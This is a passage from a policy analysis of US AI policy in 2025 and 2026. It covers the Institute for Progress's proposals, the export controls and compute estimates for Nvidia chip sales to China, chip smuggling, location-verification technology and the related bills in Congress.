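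In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, less than a quarter of what the institute wanted. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the money to endanger the bill (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Earlier that month, two members of Congress, Obernolte and Trahan, had circulated a broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would reportedly have authorized $100 million a year.

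Even the $100 million version would not have guaranteed CAISI any money, because Congress provides funding in separate appropriations laws. But a statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the center or easily changing its purpose.

By August IFP was calling $84 million a minimum and also wanted CAISI to place staff inside AI companies and sign contracts with them, for example to subsidize their safety teams' computing power. With staff inside the companies, the government would learn much more about what they are doing. The contracts could create a conflict of interest, since CAISI would be helping to fund companies whose models it evaluates.

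### Which projects found backers

Many think tank plans are never carried out, and the Launch Sequence was at particular risk because its largest security projects depended on federal money. Operation Warp Speed, the best precedent in the foreword, got its money for COVID vaccines after the pandemic had started, whereas the institute was asking officials to fund its projects before an emergency.

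Five months after publication, the institute's new call for pitches listed what had happened to the original 16 proposals. Four had found money or a possible route into law:

- **X-Labs**, Caleb Watney's plan for independent research organizations, had "inspired" the National Science Foundation's Tech Labs program and a bipartisan bill, according to the institute.
- **Biotech's Lost Archive** had led to a philanthropic fund that would buy technical documents from drug companies.
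- **The Replication Engine**, a plan to check scientific results automatically, was the basis of a bill that somebody was drafting for Congress.
- **The Great Refactor** had won grants for Bradley to explore founding a nonprofit.

Only the Great Refactor is a security project, and some of its money came from the institute itself. An exploratory grant is also far less than $100 million. The same list included authors who were still working on their ideas, including Nevo at RAND, but that is weak evidence of success when the work is already part of an author's job.

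X-Labs is the most convincing case of influence. According to IFP, the science foundation had a ten-year, $1.5 billion initiative of the same name by August 2026. Deliverome Bio, a nonprofit that studies how to deliver medicines to particular cells, also launched through the Launch Sequence in May 2026, with philanthropic seed money. Both successes are in science, where funding was easier to find.

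The institute seems to have taken the objection seriously, because it reopened the program with changes. It now asks for pitches of 200 to 400 words, preferably from people who would run the project, and helps those it selects write a full plan, meet funders and recruit a leader. It pays $10,000 for each published plan. It also relies less on Congress. The OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, and the institute said philanthropies were asking it for ideas.

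A few donors could pay for the Great Refactor, but private money suits the other two projects less well. Philanthropists could fund much of Patchlight, but they cannot offer AI companies faster permits or set up an office inside the Defense Department. In August 2026, all three projects were still on the institute's list of recommendations to the government.

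## Selling AI chips to China, 2025 to 2026: the estimates and the dispute

The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In November it refused to permit sales of a stronger chip, the B30A, but in December it approved sales of the H200. The Institute for Progress opposed selling any of these chips to China and estimated how much computing power China would gain from them. Other opponents used its estimates in Congress and in their own reports.

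### The H20 and Fist's testimony

On April 8, 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek, whose cheap models had persuaded some people that export controls had failed. Fist replied that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year, so DeepSeek was close to the trend. The company also still relied on Nvidia chips, and its founder had said that its problem was the chip embargo, not money. Fist called export controls "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to China matching American AI. The founder's complaint is good evidence that a lack of chips was holding DeepSeek back, but it doesn't show that this was the only obstacle.

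By April 16 the government had told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The institute and several other groups had asked for this requirement in March. According to *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview that day, Fist called the restriction overdue because more than a million H20s had gone to China in 2024.

The H20 scores only about 2,400 on the government's main measure, compared with about 15,800 for the H200. BIS calculates the score by multiplying the number of calculations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it uses. But the score leaves out the fast memory that makes the H20 good at running models. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation from memory, so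 its processors often sit idle waiting for the data.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration said it would allow H20 sales again. In September the Chinese government told its own companies to stop buying Nvidia's products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025).

### The B30A and the institute's method

Trump suggested on August 11, 2025 that he might let China have a weaker version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips. "Take 30% to 50% off of it," he said, according to Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia's B30A Could Destroy the U.S.'s AI Advantage*. Nvidia was reportedly planning such a chip, the B30A, with half the processors and half the memory of its flagship B300 at about half the price.

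The institute answered with two reports, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* in October 2025 and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* in December 2025. Hopper is the generation before Blackwell and includes the H20 and H200. The table compares the chips using figures from both reports.

| Chip | Processing score | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | US decision on sales to China |
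|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Restricted in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Approved in December 2025 |
| B30A, as reported | 30,000 | 4.0 | Refused in November 2025 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 8.0 | Never approved |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 to 13,600 | 3.2 | None (a Chinese chip) |

BIS requires a license for chips as dense as the B30A if they score above 1,600. The institute thought a single chip's score mattered less than performance per dollar, because a buyer can link two B30As to do the work of one B300. Compared with a B300 training cluster, an equivalent B30A cluster would cost 1.1 times as much for servers, twice as much for networking and 0.8 times as much for energy. Servers make up 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, so a Chinese lab could match an American one for about 24 percent more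 money.

The institute then estimated how many chips each country would gain in 2026:

1. It converted every chip into B300-equivalents according to its processing score. An Ascend 910C counts as about a fifth of a B300.
2. From Nvidia's revenue and prices, it estimated that the company would produce 2.31 million B300-equivalents in 2025. It assumed that the total stock of Nvidia chips would then grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which requires 4.34 million new ones.
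3. Nvidia uses about 63 percent of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all American-designed AI chips. Dividing 4.34 million by 0.63 gives 6.89 million for all American companies.
4. Outside forecasts put Huawei's 2026 output between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 percent of the American figure. The institute averaged the two and added half again for other Chinese companies, for a total of 167,000.
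5. It assumed that American buyers would get 75 percent of the chips that did not go to China, and other countries the remaining 25 percent.

With no sales to China and no smuggling, American buyers would get 5.17 million B300-equivalents, 31 times China's own 167,000. If China bought 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, it would gain another 1.13 million. The American advantage would then fall to 4.0 times if factories could make enough extra chips to fill the Chinese orders, or to 3.3 times if they could not and each chip sold to China left one fewer for other buyers.

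| Scenario for 2026 | What China obtains | US advantage if supply can expand | US advantage if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | Nothing | 31 | 31 |
| Ban with smuggling | 4% of US companies' planned output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| "Conservative" sales | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| "Baseline" sales | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| "Aggressive" sales | 45% of all US companies' planned output | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

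(For the last scenario with expanding supply, the institute printed 31 percent, but its result only works with 45 percent.)

The results depend much more on how many chips China buys than on how many it makes. If Chinese companies made twice as many chips as the institute expected, the advantage would fall from 31 to about 15 under a perfect ban, but only from 4.0 to 3.5 under the "conservative" sales scenario. Doubts about the Huawei forecasts therefore do little to weaken the argument against sales.

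The estimates of demand are more open to criticism. The 26 percent figure is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45 percent figure comes from a different industry, chipmaking equipment, in a year when Chinese companies were stockpiling it. Both estimates assume that neither the American nor the Chinese government would limit purchases, but both did.

The ratio also covers only chips made in 2026. The institute estimated the existing American lead in AI supercomputers at about 5 to 1, so the overall lead would be well below 31 to 1 even under a perfect ban.

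Another problem is that B300-equivalents measure arithmetic speed and leave out memory. A million H20s count as about 40,000 B300s, although their combined memory bandwidth equals that of 500,000. The unit therefore misses most of what made the H20 worth restricting. It also understates how useful Huawei's chips are for running models, since a 910C has a fifth of a B300's arithmetic speed but two-fifths of its memory bandwidth.

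In November 2025 the administration decided against exporting the B30A. Trump said the United States would not let anybody else have the most advanced chips.

### The H200 approval

The institute published its report on Hopper chips on December 7, 2025. Soon afterwards Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow exports of the H200.

The institute argued that the H200 still mattered, although it was a generation old. As of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips from the H200's generation, Hopper. An H200 cluster would cost about 50 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same training performance, but the Chinese government could subsidize part of that cost.

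Nvidia had advertised its Blackwell systems as 30 times better than the H200 at running models. The institute divided that figure by 2 because companies could not yet use Blackwell's fastest arithmetic at scale, by 3.5 because Nvidia's test favored systems with many closely linked chips, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. Multiplied together, these adjustments reduce the figure by a factor of about 18, which leaves Blackwell 1.7 times better.

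The second step is doubtful because it assumes that Chinese engineers could link far more H200s than Nvidia's current products allow. Industry experts told the institute that if the engineers could not do this, Blackwell would be 2.5 to 5 times better value for a typical large model.

The "fastest arithmetic" in the first step uses 4-bit numbers. Chips can calculate faster with fewer bits per number, but they make larger rounding errors. In 2025 companies mostly trained their models with 8 or 16 bits. A B300 is three times as fast with 4 bits as with 8, while Hopper and Huawei chips cannot do 4-bit arithmetic, so the institute gave two sets of results. With no sales or smuggling, the American advantage in 2026 would be 21 using 8-bit arithmetic and 49 using 4-bit. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce it to between 1.3 and 4.0 using 8-bit arithmetic and between 2.1 and 6.7 using 4-bit. With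 8-bit arithmetic, selling the older H200 would reduce the advantage nearly as much as selling the B30A.

Washington attached conditions to the sales it approved. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers had bought, and sellers had to check their customers to prevent military use. The government also takes 25 percent of the price. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* explains that it collects this share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

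CNAS (2026) calculated that if Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers, the cap would let China buy up to 850,000, or nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents with AMD's chips included. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* concluded from the institute's estimates of Chinese production that this equaled about two years of output.

On the institute's scale, 900,000 H200s are about 237,000 B300-equivalents. Adding them to China's 167,000 would reduce the American advantage from 31 times to about 13 times. This large drop is still much smaller than in any of the institute's scenarios for open sales. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued that the real question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million.

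### What China bought

China bought almost no Nvidia H200 chips in the first half of 2026. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American reluctance was not the main reason. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

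The Chinese government was holding the chips back, but in August it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent under individual import licenses. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American license, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

On November 17 Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended October 25, and that it had stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason for stopping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

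The last number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. H200s cost at least $40,000 each in 2025, so 600,000 of them would be worth about $24 billion, ten times the $2.4 billion Nvidia sold in the quarter. The sales figure is more reliable because it comes from the company's own results. At $40,000 to $55,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 44,000 to 60,000 H200s, or at most 16,000 B300-equivalents, which is less than a tenth of what the institute expected Chinese companies to make in a year.

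The institute had not expected Beijing to limit purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. In October 2025 it wrote that China's restrictions on Nvidia chips would probably be "short-lived or reduced in scope" because Huawei could not meet demand. In December it argued that Chinese companies would want large numbers of H200s, which Beijing had not yet restricted. The companies probably did want them, but their government would not let them buy many. They also had other sources of computing power, including smuggled chips and data centers abroad, so low H200 sales do not prove that they could manage without American hardware.

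### The case for selling

Supporters argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips write software for them, which makes it expensive to switch to another brand. If the United States cuts off the supply, those engineers have to make Huawei's chips work instead. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). ITIF argued that the American ban had served Beijing's goal of getting Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, even if they were worse.

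The events of 2026 support ITIF's account of what Beijing wants, but they give much less support to the idea that selling chips will stop Beijing from achieving it. Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, and both times Beijing limited purchases to protect its own chipmakers. Supporters of selling chips can reply that the April 2025 ban convinced China not to rely on American suppliers. That may well be true, but if so, a new offer of chips could not easily change China's mind.

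The institute conceded that a complete ban could in theory push expert developers such as DeepSeek to improve Huawei's software. But it thought this was happening anyway, since the Chinese government had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei chips, which caused a training run to fail. It also argued that better software would be of little use if Huawei could not make enough chips.

Another version of the objection is that bans speed up Huawei's progress by giving it customers and money. James reported in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips had come to dominate the Chinese market. Brookings pointed out that a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu, built with Huawei chips, was much cheaper to use than comparable American models. The model is good evidence that Huawei's chips are usable for serious work, which weakens the institute's description of them as unreliable.

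Huawei could lead China's protected market for AI chips and still make too few to meet most of the demand. The institute reported that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips came out of the factory without defects, compared with 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which China had barely begun to make. China's expected production of this memory in 2026 was enough for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. To make more, Huawei would have to use imported memory, which it had stockpiled before the United States restricted sales of it to China.

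These numbers are all forecasts from 2025. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate banking committee that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's in mid-2026, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027 (Feith 2026). He also pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. That shows that Beijing would have backed its chipmakers anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder.

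Sales to China also bring in money that American companies can spend on research. How much a ban would cost them depends on whether factories can keep up with demand, which also matters in the institute's scenarios. If factories can't keep up, Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers and loses little. If they can, a ban does reduce Nvidia's revenue, but allowing sales to China would not take chips away from Americans. The strongest arguments for and against sales therefore depend on opposite assumptions about supply. In November 2026 supply still seemed tight, since Kress said that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect Nvidia's overall revenue.

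The two sides also differ about how quickly AI will progress, and the Brookings article states this condition in its title. If AI will become enormously powerful within a few years, the country with more computing power in those years may gain a lasting advantage, and it makes sense to give up future sales in China. If progress is slower, the United States has more to lose from a strong Chinese competitor in the 2030s. The institute's estimates cover a single year, so they cannot settle this disagreement.

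### Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

An AI chip is useful for leading work for roughly four years. A chipmaking machine can keep producing new chips for longer, and engineers learn from using it. The institute therefore regarded limits on chip sales as the best short-term policy and limits on equipment as the best long-term one. Its low forecasts for Huawei also depend on its assumption that the United States and its allies would keep and tighten equipment controls.

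The most important machines are for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and the Netherlands has kept it out of China since 2019 under American pressure. China can still buy some of the older machines that use deep ultraviolet light and print through a layer of water. The institute wanted to stop all sales of these to China, since even the less advanced models can make AI processors.

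Chinese companies were reportedly testing a prototype of their own, but the institute expected them to need many years. ASML sold its first commercial machine of this kind in 2003, and in 2018 TSMC began making chips at the level China now needs.

A ban on new sales would leave China with the machines it already has, so repairs and spare parts matter too. The United States also cannot restrict these sales and services alone. Feith told the committee that Dutch and Japanese companies were selling China tools, parts and servicing that American companies could not, although American companies also had loopholes.

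The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress meant to close this gap, would restrict selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China and servicing it there. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines that rely on American technology. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement to get American permission, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

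The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill and says the Netherlands should decide what its companies export. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said allies should agree on such limits together. Dutch opposition is also a practical problem, because American officials need Dutch help to find out which machines are in China and who repairs them.

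### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the defense bill

IAPS noted that in 2026 no law prevented the administration from changing its policy and allowing Blackwell chips to be sold to China. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that negotiators had agreed on by early December would ban sales of chips of Blackwell's class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block a license for less powerful but still advanced chips. The bill would also limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, and Feith said it would speed up exports to allies.

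The H200 would fall under the 30-day review, not the ban. Congress has a similar power over large arms sales, but blocking one takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If the chip review works the same way, Congress could rarely stop a sale the president wanted, but the administration would have to announce and defend it.

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July 2026 (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). That version also includes the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns the tracking of exported chips. The Chinese government denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included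 in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill.

Congress could still drop the measure at the last stage. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House helped remove a similar one, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill. In a November column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave chip controls out again to avoid harming the American chip industry.

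On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate banking committee, backed the package for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, then said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, IO+ reported on December 8. Neither act had become law by that date.

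### Who used the estimates

Others soon used the institute's estimates. In June 2026 testimony, Feith gave senators its figures of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. IAPS used the same Huawei range to judge the H200 cap, and Carnegie cited the institute's estimate that China would buy more than two million chips in a year if it could.

Reports of the estimates did not always include the assumptions behind them. A news story, *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*, put the American advantage at four to one if the United States exported "a small amount" of B30As, but in the institute's calculation that result requires sales of more than two million.

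It is harder to show that the estimates changed a decision. The refusal to allow exports of the B30A came within weeks of the October report, so the report may have helped, but many other people were making the same case. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at RAND, for example, told Domino Theory that exporting the chip would be a "drastic and unprecedented weakening" of the controls. The H200 decision went against the institute's position almost as soon as its second report appeared.

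Trump's stated reason also differs from the institute's. He wanted to keep the most advanced chips in the United States, which is a rule about individual chips. The institute had argued that total computing power and performance per dollar matter more, and that Chinese labs could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Refusing the B30A and selling the H200 makes sense under Trump's rule, but by the institute's reasoning large sales of either would be a mistake. The cap on H200 sales is closer to the institute's view because it limits quantity, but there is no good evidence that BIS took the idea from the institute. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the institute supports, would mostly follow Trump's rule, with a ban on Blackwell-class chips and case-by-case licenses for the H200.

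## Chip smuggling, location checks and remote access, 2025 to December 2026

Some Chinese companies use American AI chips without Washington's approval, either by buying smuggled chips or renting chips in data centers outside China. A limit on sales loses much of its effect if either route stays open.

Tim Fist has studied chip smuggling since 2023, and the Institute for Progress has called for chips whose location can be verified. By early December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted the remote rental of AI chips, and Congress was close to passing a law on tracking exported chips.

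### How restricted chips reach China

Smugglers usually buy chips through a shell company, a business with no real operations, in a country where the sale looks legal. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, describe a case that journalists uncovered:

1. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia.
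2. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian company with its own website and email address.
3. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data center and kept the chips there for a while, to fool any inspectors from Nvidia.
4. Some weeks later, the chips left for China.

Some smugglers use shell companies, which can be set up in hours or days for a few thousand dollars but can take years to investigate. Others have labeled their chip shipments as tea or toys.

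Nvidia usually sells its chips to server makers such as Supermicro. The servers may then pass through several distributors, so Nvidia often does not know who ends up with them. The law gives it little reason to find out, because an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully. BIS can fine a company that did not know about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

Some cases have reached the courts. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. In a second case, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 per chip, closer to the price of an eight-chip server than of a single chip, so the plot may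 have involved several thousand chips.

### Estimating the number

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips, so the researchers had to build a model from news reports and run it many times with different assumptions.

The model has two smuggling routes. In one, many small vendors each sell a modest number of chips. Journalists had found about 70 sellers who openly advertised restricted chips, and had verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were 38 to 150 vendors, with the average vendor selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the other route, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China.

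Most of the uncertainty in the first route comes from the number of chips each vendor sells. If 70 vendors each sell 17 chips a month, the total is about 14,000 a year, and if they each sell 1,000, it is 840,000. The evidence on sales comes from a few news stories, which are more likely to cover large deals than small ones, though they may also have missed the most professional smugglers.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips. This total is weak independent support for the estimate, because many sellers gave no figure, some listings were probably fake, and different sellers may have advertised the same chips. The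 listings can prove little beyond the existence of the market, which is mainly what Grunewald and Fist used them to show.

Their evidence from Singapore is weaker. They noted that 18 percent of Nvidia's 2024 revenue came from there, far more than local AI companies could account for. But Nvidia has said that many customers use Singapore as a billing address for chips that go elsewhere, so the figure is poor evidence of smuggling.

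At one point, Grunewald and Fist wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, which is too confident for a range that starts at 10,000. Others have since left out the range altogether. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, wrote only that an estimated 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion had gone to China.

Even so, smuggling almost certainly grew. In CNAS (2023), Fist and Grunewald guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China in 2023. They gave an even chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. By 2025, journalists had documented single orders of 2,000 chips or more. They also reported that smuggled chips arrived within weeks and cost little more than legal ones in the United States. The low markup suggests that smugglers did not expect to get caught often.

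How much the smuggling matters depends on what else China can get. The 2025 estimate was that smuggled chips supplied 1 to 40 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. Most of the reported cases involved H100s. On the institute's scale, 140,000 H100s equal about 37,000 B300s. But the institute assumed about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than seven times as many, in its 2026 scenario where China gets chips only by smuggling. That is plausible only if smugglers kept pace with the rapid growth in American production.

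### The enforcement budget

BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024. If smugglers moved $5–7 billion worth of chips that year, they moved goods worth roughly 90 to 130 times that budget. Profits are a fairer comparison, since smugglers have to buy the chips. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers could spend more than 15 times as much on their operations as BIS could on enforcing the chip controls.

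One BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including the countries smugglers use most. In China, local law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate.

Grunewald and Fist supported the White House's request to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. They argued that the increase would pay for itself if it led to fines on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, less than 2 percent of their smuggling estimate. This argument is optimistic, because a Malaysian shell company can close before it pays a fine. BIS has a much better chance of collecting from a large manufacturer, as it did in 2023 when it fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei.

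Two of their other proposals would give BIS more information. BIS could, without a new law, require anyone who sold or moved more than 100 controlled chips abroad to report it within a month. An insider at a server distributor probably knows more about a suspicious order than an investigator could learn in a year, so Congress could also promise informants a share of the penalties, like the 10 to 30 percent that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays.

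### How a location check works

An AI chip is itself a computer, so it can help to show where it is. The method that Grunewald and Fist favored measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted "landmark" server in a known place:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, with a digital signature to show that the request is genuine.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back immediately.
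3. The server checks the chip's signature, which identifies the chip that answered.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the answer, and works out how far away the chip could be.

A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server's request within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China or the island province of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometers away.

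The result is a maximum distance, and the chip is probably much closer because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by slowing its response, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a cautious inspector might assume a radio link and use a limit of 1,500 kilometers, which would still rule out China in this example.

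Data centers close to China are harder to check. If a data center is 150 kilometers from the border and the landmark server is next to it, the answer has to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds. The government or the chipmaker would therefore need many landmark servers in places where delays are short.

Location checks can raise false alarms. A busy network can delay a chip's response from 10 milliseconds to 40, which raises its maximum possible distance to 4,000 kilometers and no longer rules out China. Repeating the test and using the shortest time mostly solves this problem. But a chip cannot respond if it is switched off, under repair or in a data center with no outside connection. If companies exported a million chips and 1 percent failed a monthly check for innocent reasons, someone would have to explain 10,000 failures every month. A missing response is therefore a good reason to question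 the owner, but it does not prove smuggling.

A smuggler gains nothing by relaying the landmark server's message from Malaysia to a chip in China, because the relay adds delay. The smuggler could instead extract the chip's secret key and copy it to a device near the server, or alter the chip's software so that it reveals the key. The difficulty depends on how well the chipmaker protected the key, and a government laboratory is more likely to succeed than a reseller. A smuggler could also ignore the check, and the chip would keep working in China because a location check does not switch anything off.

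The check is still useful because it shows which buyer's chips have disappeared, so the seller can refuse that buyer's next order. A smuggler would then have to create a new company for every batch and find someone willing to sell to it.

The location test reveals roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. In the design that Grunewald and Fist described, the chipmaker gets no other data, and the owner chooses when to take the test. But they also suggested that BIS require regular tests as a condition of export, which would leave the owner much less choice. Whoever ran the servers would also learn how many chips each company had in each region, which companies may consider a trade secret.

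Chipmakers could add the feature to controlled chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that runs on the hardware. This would be much cheaper than redesigning the chips.

### Conditional export controls

Tao Burga, an IFP technology fellow who works on export controls and AI security, favors "conditional export controls", which would make a chip with approved security features easier to export than the same chip without them. The institute's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan takes the same approach.

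The approach suits the institute because it trades away a requirement for government permission. It also leaves the engineering to companies that understand their own chips, and it rewards whoever finds a better design. A law that requires one method could lock in a poor design.

Unlike a simple ban, easier rules for chips with approved features could let smugglers get more chips than before if they learn to defeat a feature. The same small staff at BIS would have to test the features well and withdraw approval quickly when one failed.

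The incentive also depends on strict rules for everyone else. After the Commerce Department gave up on the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, an ordinary buyer in Malaysia or Singapore could in practice get advanced chips without a license, so BIS could not reward safer chips with an exemption there. BIS began requiring licenses in those countries in November 2026, but its main exemption was for companies headquartered in the United States, not for chips whose location could be verified.

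### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. The bill took a more direct approach than Burga's. It would have required location verification on restricted chips within six months, and required exporters to tell BIS when location checks no longer showed that a chip was outside the countries of concern.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that chip tracking was feasible. Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because Nvidia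 put nothing in writing and did not confirm it.

Nvidia's own actions are better evidence that tracking is practical. On November 30, the company announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers (cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reported that the software can track processors for US government audits. The requirement makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking is impractical, though it does not prove that the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

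By then, lawmakers had given companies more choice. Newsroom America described a draft that would accept inspections of data centers, statements by the companies themselves, or location signals from the chips. Only the signals would make smuggling technically harder. The broker in the Malaysian case rented a data center specifically to pass an inspection, and a smuggler who sets up a fake company will also sign a false statement.

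Under the version of the act that negotiators planned to put in the annual defense bill, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Faisal. Much of the act's effect would therefore depend on the rule the department wrote. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the act, but it had not become law by early December.

### Backdoors and trust

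Nvidia's second objection does not depend on feasibility. It has argued publicly that building backdoors (hidden means of access) or kill switches (which let someone disable a chip remotely) into its chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. Foreign customers could switch to a supplier that Washington does not control.

The worry about trust is reasonable. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but foreign customers cannot easily check that.

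Supporters reply that a location check is neither of these things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the technology could work at scale "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". That is correct for the design described above, in which the chip responds to a query about itself and nobody else can control it. Data center operators also run Nvidia software on these chips, so they already have to trust the company's updates.

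But customers also have to trust that the US government will stop at checking location. Once every exported chip has to report to a server, a later government could require chips to shut down when they fail a check. The institute's March 2025 proposal already had a broader aim than confirming location, since it covered features that hinder misuse as well as smuggling. Congress could address much of this concern by limiting what the checks may collect and forbidding remote shutdown. Publishing the software would also help, because foreign customers could see what it does.
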